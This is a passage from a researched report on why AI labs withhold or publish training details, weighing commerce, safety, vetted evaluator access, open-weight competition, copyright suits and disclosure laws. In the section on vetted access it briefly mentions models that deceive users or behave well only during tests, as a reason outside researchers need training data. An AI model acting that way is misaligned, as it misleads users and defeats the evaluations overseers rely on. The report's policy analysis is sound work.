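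Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-related information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its description of training information as commercially sensitive agrees with the table. It is also stronger evidence than a critic's accusation, because the company had no obvious reason to make itself look less public-spirited.

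Anthropic's commercial and safety reasons for withholding information were harder to separate a few weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, the non-profit that also tested o3, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, which Anthropic said was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping other developers would both hurt Anthropic's business and intensify the race that Bostrom worried about.

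White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter to a House of Commons committee, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The racing argument is more convincing here than for a learning rate. According to the letter, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI's role in research caused most of the acceleration. If other labs could copy how Anthropic uses AI in its research, they might speed up too.

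It is therefore nearly accurate to call safety a pretext for some of these decisions, though not for all. A lab that cites safety for hiding its parameter count would probably hide it for competitive reasons even if everyone agreed that publishing it was harmless, so resolving the safety debate wouldn't by itself reverse much of the withholding. Cottier suggested a largely separate motive, which is to avoid regulation by drawing less attention to what a model can do. The labs' enthusiasm for publishing test scores suggests that this motive is weak.

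### Whether vetted access can replace publication

Safety is also a reason to publish. Outside researchers who want to know why a model deceives its users, or whether it has learned to behave well only during tests, need to know what it was trained on and what its developers rewarded. Without that, they can describe the behaviour but often can't find the cause. Meta's researchers made a similar argument when they released OPT-175B in 2022, writing that restricted access had limited the study of how and why language models work. If they were right, withholding makes AI less safe by slowing research into these problems.

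The usual reply is that a lab can show the details to a few trusted outsiders without telling its competitors. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, which let the team examine internal evidence about research speed that no published training report would have contained. An evaluator inside a lab can also watch a model develop during training and question the staff, which a reader of even a long technical paper can't do.

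The Anthropic assessment also shows that vetted access doesn't yet let outsiders fully verify a reviewer's work. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing, but had to trust METR about what it contained. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic also refused to give the committee the unredacted report, so Members of Parliament faced the same difficulty.

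The independence of evaluators is a separate problem. Reuters noted that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The post acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay for them. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reported widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

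Technical arrangements may solve part of the problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot audit of Google DeepMind by AVERI, an auditing organisation that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it couldn't prepare its model for them. A similar method could protect the lab's secrets from the evaluator. But this kind of method suits tests with fixed questions better than open-ended research, in which people don't know in advance what they will need to look at.

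Vetted access works best for checking a lab's claims. An evaluator can confirm a model's size, look for test questions in the training data, or check that a safeguard works, and then publish a yes-or-no answer. It works less well for research that depends on many people trying different ideas, or on comparing how several labs train their models. If labs forbid evaluators from working at two companies at once, as some proposed in October 2026, nobody outside the labs may be able to make those comparisons. Researchers without access to a 2026 flagship model also can't afford to build their own version, as students did when they couldn't get GPT-2.

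Vetted access could also let labs withhold training details from the public for longer. A lab that gives METR access can answer the complaint that nobody checks its work without publishing any more about training. Regulators and customers who mainly want assurance may accept that, which would leave academic researchers alone in asking for details such as the learning rate.

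## Weighing the reasons to publish

Publishing can help a lab recruit staff, sell more chips or hosting, earn the trust of cautious customers, or attract users who would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Several labs publish for these reasons. But a lab gets most of the benefit from releasing its weights or writing a paper. Apart from chip sellers and publicly minded projects such as Ai2, few developers gain much by releasing their training data and code as well.

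### Credit for researchers

Cottier found in 2022 that developers of the largest language models almost always published their hyperparameters. Recruitment seemed to be a large part of the reason. Researchers can judge a result more easily when they know how the authors got it. They also want others to be able to check their work, because that builds their reputations. A lab that published its methods should therefore have found it easier to hire them.

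This incentive was weaker than it looked. Within six months of Cottier's study, OpenAI and Google had both released flagship models without their training settings, and both kept hiring. Pay can evidently make up for much of the credit researchers lose when their work isn't published. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join the group that later built the closed model Muse Spark.

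The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind's stricter vetting of papers had contributed to some departures. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, one reason he gave was the difficulty of publishing on everything he thought important. But Brundage worked on policy, and the DeepMind scientists wanted to publish their research, so a lab could satisfy people like them while still hiding the data and settings of its main product.

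Credit matters more to people who don't yet have a reputation. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's OLMo models, gave a guest lecture at Harvard called *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). One of his four reasons for building open models is that they offered a distinctive career to someone who wasn't an AI insider. Credit probably matters more to little-known labs too. Few people had heard of EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, before it published its models, whereas OpenAI no longer needs a paper to attract applicants.

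### What journals can demand

Scientists can also refuse to treat a result as science until they can check it, and journals can support them. The best test of this so far is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got a written outline of the algorithm and a website that limited their daily predictions and didn't let them test most potential drugs.

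More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that *Nature* had not enforced its own policy on sharing code. Days later, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so in November 2024. The protest clearly had some effect, since DeepMind had announced no such plan when the paper came out.

DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold 3 under a licence that forbids commercial use. Academics had to apply to Google for the weights, and DeepMind did not release the training code. By the definitions above, AlphaFold 3 went from a model behind a website to one with restricted weights. Other groups had meanwhile started building their own versions. Researchers at MIT released one, Boltz-1, the same month, with its training code and permission for commercial use.

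Peer review also led DeepSeek to disclose a little more. According to Scientific American's article on the *Nature* paper about R1, the company responded to referees by adding technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. It still didn't release the data itself.

A journal can pressure only labs that want to publish in it. DeepMind had a scientific audience for AlphaFold 3, and DeepSeek gained standing by being the first major language-model developer to go through peer review at *Nature*. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own, so no editor could require it to disclose anything. Journals have the least influence over flagship chatbots because companies sell them to people who don't read *Nature*.

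### Selling chips and hosting

Nvidia, which published Megatron's training code to help sell its chips, now releases more for its Nemotron models. They are Lambert's main example of a position between open weights and full openness, because Nvidia releases much but not all of the data. In December 2025, Nvidia said it would release the Nemotron 3 family's weights and training software, along with all the data it had the right to redistribute.

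Economists call this commoditising a complement. If models become cheap and plentiful, people spend more on what they need to run them. In *Podcast #21*, a discussion with the analyst Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) sees Nvidia doing this, and Amazon too, since it also makes its own chips.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for writing software and carrying out long tasks. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, describes the launch, which included a new chip system, as a bet on cheaper AI for businesses. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed the model and the chip system together. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), customers may run, modify and pass on the model without a licence fee, but a company with revenue above $20 million a year needs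 a separate agreement to sell Ergo as a hosted service. Amazon seems to expect to make its money from hosting, so it gives the model to customers but keeps larger hosting companies from using Ergo to undercut it.

Amazon's new chip system is for running models, while Nvidia also earns a great deal from people who train them. Nvidia therefore has a reason that Amazon lacks to publish training code and data. If every university and start-up could train a Nemotron-like model from scratch, Nvidia would sell more chips. Amazon benefits when people run Ergo, which requires only the weights.

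Nvidia's openness hasn't reached the strongest models. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.0 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of AI agents, compared with 70.0 for Ergo and 73.3 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Amazon chose which tests to show, but took these scores from an independent leaderboard. (Nvidia announced a newer model, Nemotron 4 Super, on the same day as Ergo, so the comparison was already going out of date.)

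### Reassuring business customers

IBM publishes more than other large companies partly because its customers include banks and hospitals. They have to explain their software to regulators, and may prefer a supplier that can say where the training data came from. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest-scoring companies in their 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

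The fourth company in that group, Amazon, scored only 39, just below the average for all 13. The four average 68, compared with about 29 for the other nine. Some of that difference comes from effort, because all four wrote their own reports for the index and most of the others didn't. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own, and they average about 36. So business suppliers do seem more open, though four companies are too few to say how much more.

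Business customers don't necessarily need publication. IBM's arrangement with auditors may satisfy a bank's compliance department, but it doesn't let researchers download the data. Amazon says that open weights give customers control because they can run Ergo on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data, but customers can do both without seeing Amazon's data.

### Winning users

Chinese labs have gained the most users by releasing weights. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese labs had built seven of the eight. These figures overstate Chinese labs' share of all AI use because they leave out anyone who goes directly to ChatGPT or to a lab's own API.

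Releasing weights helps these labs reach customers who don't want to send data to China. A European company, for example, can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers. Outside developers then adapt the model, write tools for it and get used to working with it. The lab can also sell a hosted version to customers who don't want to run the model themselves. DeepSeek felt secure enough in August 2026 to raise its price for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla records as the first such rise by an open-weight developer.

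The hope of gaining users also gives these labs little reason to publish their training code. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a shortage of good tools for deploying them. A lab would do more to fix that by writing better software for running its model than by publishing its training code, because few users could afford to retrain the model even with it.

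### Open release as a reaction

Several of the most important open releases were responses to another lab's secrecy. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020, and three groups spent much of the next two years building alternatives that outsiders could study. EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 to give researchers wider access, including those working on safety. Meta released OPT-175B in May for much the same reason. In July BigScience, an international collaboration, released BLOOM. BigScience said in its announcement that universities, non-profits and smaller companies found it hard to create, study or even use such models, and that it meant BLOOM "to change this status quo".

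These projects also helped one another. EleutherAI's volunteers built a large dataset called the Pile without funding and published it, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B.

Even developers who were protesting against secrecy didn't always publish everything. Meta and BigScience drew on public datasets, but neither had released its complete final dataset when Cottier checked in 2022. Lambert lists BigScience's model, BLOOM, as fully open, which describes its aims fairly but slightly overstates how open its data was.

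By 2025 the closed labs were reacting too. In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not everyone there agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. That August, OpenAI responded to DeepSeek's open weights by releasing its own open-weight GPT-OSS models, but it matched DeepSeek only on weights.

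The American releases of late 2026 follow the same pattern. Besides Ergo, they include Beam from Reflection AI in October and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines in November. In their podcast, Lambert and Brand connect these releases to pressure on China and to customers who want a good open model without long-term dependence on Chinese suppliers. A company that wants an American alternative to Kimi needs only the weights. EleutherAI and BigScience wanted to let scientists study large models, which is easier with the training data, so they disclosed more than the newer projects do.

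### Projects with a public mission

Most developers that still publish everything don't sell models. Lambert's lecture gives four current examples: EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project. Only Hugging Face is an ordinary company, and its business is a website where people share models.

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a government-backed model with versions of 8 and 70 billion weights. Mozilla praises it for coming with its data and training code. Taxpayers had paid for the computers, and the developers published the training recipe so that other countries and companies could inspect the model and build on it.

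Competition gives these developers little reason to change their policy, but they depend on a few funders. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models, about half from each. Nvidia's share is another example of a chip seller paying for open models. The sum is large for a non-profit, but it would cover less than a third of the hypothetical $500 million training run used earlier. Public projects can therefore keep fully open models in existence without much influence on how the leading labs behave.

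### What open-weight releases leave out

Most open-weight developers publish much less than Ai2. Wan and colleagues divide the five open-weight developers in their 2025 index into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. The second group has had far more influence on what other developers build.

The next table compares four prominent releases from 2025. None of them came with its training data or its full training code.

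| Model | Pre-training learning rate and batch size | Amount of pre-training data | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January) | Published, for its base model | 14.8 trillion tokens | MIT |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, April) | Withheld | 36 trillion tokens | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July) | Published | 15.5 trillion tokens | MIT, with a branding condition |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, August) | Withheld | "Trillions of tokens" | Apache 2.0 |

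(MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use.)

The open-weight labs here are evenly split on whether to publish hyperparameters, which fits the earlier finding that labs decide this separately from whether to publish weights. Alibaba explains in its report that it predicted good settings from smaller experiments, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but it doesn't list them. DeepSeek went furthest towards releasing training code. In February 2025 it published several components of its training system, such as software for moving data between chips, but not the program that combines them.

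Ergo's release at least reverses an earlier decision, since Amazon had kept the weights of its 2025 flagship private. Anyone can now inspect Ergo's structure, but its size is less clear. The page where Amazon posted it lists 598 billion parameters, while Lambert puts it at about a trillion. The page probably counts each pair of compressed weights as one number.

Licences for the weights themselves have tightened. Moonshot AI asked only the largest users of Kimi K2 to display its name. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, it requires hosting services with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, according to Lambert. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, then required companies above $10 billion to pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 in August. Google, however, loosened its terms by moving its small Gemma models to Apache 2.0.

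Researchers can still download the models under these conditions, but the conditions suggest that labs are less willing to give their models to other businesses once those businesses can make substantial money from them. Lambert says it is crucial to know whether the agreements bring in revenue. If they don't, some of these labs may stop releasing weights, or go back to simpler licences and hope to earn money elsewhere.

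### Whether secrecy protects a lead

Closed labs withhold their recipes partly to stay ahead, so it matters how far ahead they are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a public closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score to the open-weight model's release. The scores come from an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

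| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model and trailed by 93 days. This gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so an average is more informative. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

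Both indexes probably understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In Amazon's results for Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on Amazon's own software tasks, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data. Amazon ran both tests and wanted Ergo to look good, but that gave it no obvious reason to favour either competitor.

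Followers were catching up faster while leaders were disclosing less. Even a gap of ten months is short compared with the two years Meta needed to match GPT-3, although OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters and the leading labs of 2026 publish almost nothing about their training. The research firm SemiAnalysis also reports a narrowing gap in scores on a composite of four tests. Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

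Hiding the training recipe is therefore probably not the main thing keeping closed labs ahead. Followers now have more chips, more experienced staff and many published methods to start from. Some may also train on the leaders' outputs, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote about trying to prevent this. Leading labs would also keep some advantages even if they published their methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by continuously training their models on feedback from their own users.

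Secrecy may still be useful. Nobody knows how long the gap would be if the leaders published everything, and helping a follower catch up a month sooner matters more when the lead is three months than when it is two years. A lab that sees its lead shrinking might therefore reasonably become more secretive. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released. If so, secrecy about unreleased work is protecting a longer lead than the public scores show.

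The gap also helps explain why followers release their weights. A lab three months behind can't easily charge the highest prices, so it gives up less revenue by letting people download its model. If this is right, labs should keep the weights of their best models private as they get closer to the frontier or find customers who will pay. Alibaba has done so at times. It released the weights of most Qwen models but offered its largest ones, Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025), only through an API.

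In 2026, Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, and six months later was also distributing Muse Spark Open, with a revenue condition like Moonshot AI's. Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 on Amazon's software tasks, compared with 65.4 for Ergo.

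## Weighing lawsuits and disclosure laws

Copyright suits give labs a strong reason to hide where their training data came from. Newer laws in Europe and California require labs to describe that data, but only in summary. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have published name hardly any sources, and an outsider could not rebuild a dataset from them. Neither law requires a lab to publish its hyperparameters or training code.

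### How a named source becomes evidence

An author who sues an AI company has to show that the company copied a particular work. If the company has named its datasets and they are public, the author can search them for the work and cite the result in the complaint. If the company hasn't named its datasets, the author has to argue from hints or from what the model can reproduce, and hope the judge lets the case go far enough for lawyers to demand internal documents.

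Even a hint about what is in a model's training data can be enough to start a lawsuit. Authors who sued OpenAI in June 2023 argued that Books2, one of the unidentified book collections in GPT-3's training data, was too large to have come from anywhere except pirate libraries.

Potential damages are large because US law sets them per work. The owner of a registered copyright can claim at least $750 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Books3, a collection of pirated books that several labs used, contained nearly 200,000 titles. If the owners had registered them all, the minimum would be about $150 million and the maximum about $30 billion. Many owners probably hadn't, so the real exposure was lower, but still far more than a lab could gain by naming the collection in a paper.

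### Meta's two papers

In February 2023, Meta described the data for its first Llama model in unusual detail. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) listed seven sources and the share of each. About 67% of the mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from two collections of books, including Books3. The researchers criticised other labs for using undocumented data, such as "Books – 2TB".

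Other developers could build an approximate copy of the dataset from this description. In April 2023 a group led by the company Together released RedPajama, a public dataset that followed Meta's list. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) includes tests of Open-LLaMA, a reproduction of Meta's model that other researchers trained on RedPajama. Ai2's paper on its own dataset, *Dolma* (2024), summarises what readers could learn from Meta's paper, including the years of the web archives, the licences of the code and the methods for removing duplicates.

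Meta said much less about the data for its next model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and adds that none of it came from Meta's own products.

| Item | Llama 1 (February 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Named data sources | Seven, with the share of each | None |
| Amount of data | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
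| Data cleaning | Steps for each source | A few general remarks |
| Learning rate, largest model | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 4 million tokens |

The Llama 2 paper gives no reason for leaving out the sources of its training data. The dates fit a legal motive but don't prove one. Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta on 7 July 2023, citing the first Llama paper's mention of Books3, and Meta released Llama 2 eleven days later. Meta had chosen the data well before the suit and may have written the paper's description of it by then. But artists had sued the makers of image generators in January, so Meta's lawyers could have seen the risk before anyone sued Meta.

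Internal documents that the court unsealed in January 2025 are better evidence. They include an email that set conditions for training Llama 3 on LibGen, a large pirate library. One condition was that Meta would not publicly disclose the use. Staff also worried that press coverage of pirated data would weaken Meta's position with regulators. These documents concern a later model, so they can't show why the Llama 2 paper was vague, but they show that legal and political risk affected what Meta was willing to disclose.

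The Llama 3.1 paper of July 2024 makes it less likely that Meta was instead hiding a valuable recipe from competitors. The paper gave the data mix by subject, which a competitor would want: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. It still didn't name the sources, which an author's lawyer would want.

### Anthropic's settlement and the open cases

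A small disclosure can lead to a much larger one, as it did for Anthropic. Three authors sued the company in August 2024, after it acknowledged training on the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3. Evidence in the case showed that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books, most of them from LibGen and one other pirate library. Anthropic settled the claims over those downloads for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

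In June 2025, before the settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later another California judge ruled for Meta in the case that Silverman and her co-plaintiffs had brought, mainly because they had not shown that Llama harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would often be illegal.

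Higher courts had not settled the question by late 2026. In September a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents writers.

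If other courts follow Alsup, a lab's liability will depend heavily on how it got its copies, and a dataset's name often reveals that. Labs would then have a reason to keep their sources secret even if training itself is fair use, though a lab that had bought or licensed everything might want to publicize that.

A lab that withholds its training data from the public may still have to reveal it in a lawsuit. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it inspect its training data on a secured computer with no internet connection, if they kept what they saw confidential. The lawyers could use the data in their case, but other authors and researchers learned nothing from it.

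### What the disclosure laws require

Four laws oblige AI developers to publish something about their models or their safety practices. The table leaves out some smaller duties and exemptions.

| Law | Who must publish | What they must publish | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU | A summary of training content, on an official template | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
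| California AB 2013 | Any developer of a generative AI system offered to Californians | A high-level summary of its datasets | January 2026 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A safety framework | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation |

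SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A lab could comply with both without disclosing anything about its training data, learning rate or code.

The EU law goes furthest on data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including post-training, and applies to open-source models. Providers must publish the summary by the time they put a new model on the EU market, or by August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025. How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from.

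| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Pages it crawled from the web | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
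| Data from its users | Which services the data came from |
| Output of AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

(A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Small companies need list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.)

In the template, providers report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba's 36 trillion would both go in the top range. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. The Commission says it meant to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

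A complete answer would therefore help a newspaper much more than a researcher. The newspaper could look for its own address among the top 10% of domains, but the researcher could not rebuild the dataset from that list without the proportions and filters. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed exact figures for size and composition, argues in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered down much of the detail.

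The threat of a fine may not be enough to make a company name a pirated source. If its annual turnover is €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, less than a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors, so the company might rather risk the fine. At a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be about as large as Anthropic's settlement.

California's AB 2013 covers similar ground but gives developers fewer instructions. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that developers must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.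 The state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

### xAI's challenge and the trade-secret objection

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. As Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, the company said that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public".

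IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak, and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets without compensation. It also argues that the law's vagueness violates the Fourteenth, because a company can't know what it must publish.

On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling as an early setback for xAI. The company appealed, and judges heard the appeal on 18 November. They had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still had to comply with the law.

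Judging by IBM's costs, data is probably the most valuable part of the training recipe. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. This is plausible if a lab has to disclose an unusual source that makes a model much better at, say, medicine, but less plausible if it only has to disclose that it used public web pages, which its competitors already assume.

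California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, adds that xAI is claiming ownership of personal and copyrighted material it got from other people. But a company's selection of material can be a trade secret even when the material isn't, which weakens CAIDP's argument. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly for disclosure because the companies control what the public can learn about systems that increasingly shape the information people get.

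xAI's complaint about vagueness seems harder to answer. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. If the 12 topics require only broad categories, xAI loses few secrets by complying, but the public also learns little. If they require more, the law becomes more useful and the trade-secret objection becomes stronger.

California legislators have also considered a stricter bill, AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works they had trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often doesn't exist. Ai2 has published the text it trained on, but even Ai2 could not easily say who owned the copyright in every web page. The objection is therefore a good reason not to require a list of works and their owners, but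 developers could still be required to list their datasets or websites.

### What labs have filed

Large labs were slow to publish the training data summaries that Europe requires. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Open Future, December 2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any. On a website that tracks the filings, Maynard later counted 11 models from seven providers with summaries on the official template, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

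Many more summaries appeared around the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counts 39 summaries as of 7 August, with 20 missing. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one. Part of the increase came from new models, and Microsoft also filed for several small, older ones. But enforcement probably did make more labs file, since Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also joined the list, whereas in early August the researchers had found only one Chinese company with a summary.

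The summaries themselves give little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without giving the version. OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals", instead of the domain names the template calls for. It also added an "Other" box to the template's yes-or-no question on whether the provider has licensed data from rights holders, and ticked that box.

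Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl. It answers the question about domains with "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which describes most of the web. Under other sources, Anthropic writes that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts". Alsup had already given more detail in his ruling, which described how Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

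These filings contain more than the labs used to publish. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5's data in its system card in much the same general terms it had used for o3 a year earlier. In the European summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also discloses that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, names the crawler and identifies three earlier OpenAI models that produced some of the data. A website owner can use this to block the crawler in future or to check whether Common Crawl holds a copy of the site. But the owner still can't tell whether OpenAI kept the pages after filtering.

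Some of the details are hard to interpret. OpenAI says it crawled the web from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. In its California disclosure, it says data collection began around 2018. The 2013 date may refer to archives that someone else collected, but readers can't tell whether it does.

The California filings are no more specific. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept closely to the "high-level summary" the law calls for and didn't describe individual datasets. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems together, so a reader can't link a source to a particular model.

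Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the European summaries and used it to grade transparency and usefulness separately.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
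| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The top grades support the copyright explanation. Pleias trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, and Bria AI trains on licensed images, so neither has much to fear from naming its sources. Both are far smaller than Google or OpenAI, so it is hard to argue that the others lacked the resources for the paperwork. In August the AI Accountability Lab noted that none of the summaries mentioned a data source then at issue in a lawsuit over AI training. Reddit, for example, had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

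A missing summary is not always a sign of secrecy. The list of models without one includes recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in Stanford's 2025 transparency index. The researchers call the list preliminary and complain that summaries are very hard to find, so some of the missing ones may exist. If these two don't, IBM and Writer answered Stanford's long questionnaire but did not complete a shorter form that the law requires.

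The Commission has started to press companies that haven't complied. In late August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including companies that had published no summary. A company that ignores repeated requests can face a fine. The Commission can also check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, so it can challenge answers such as ".com". It has said it won't check whether a provider used any particular work.

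### What regulators can see

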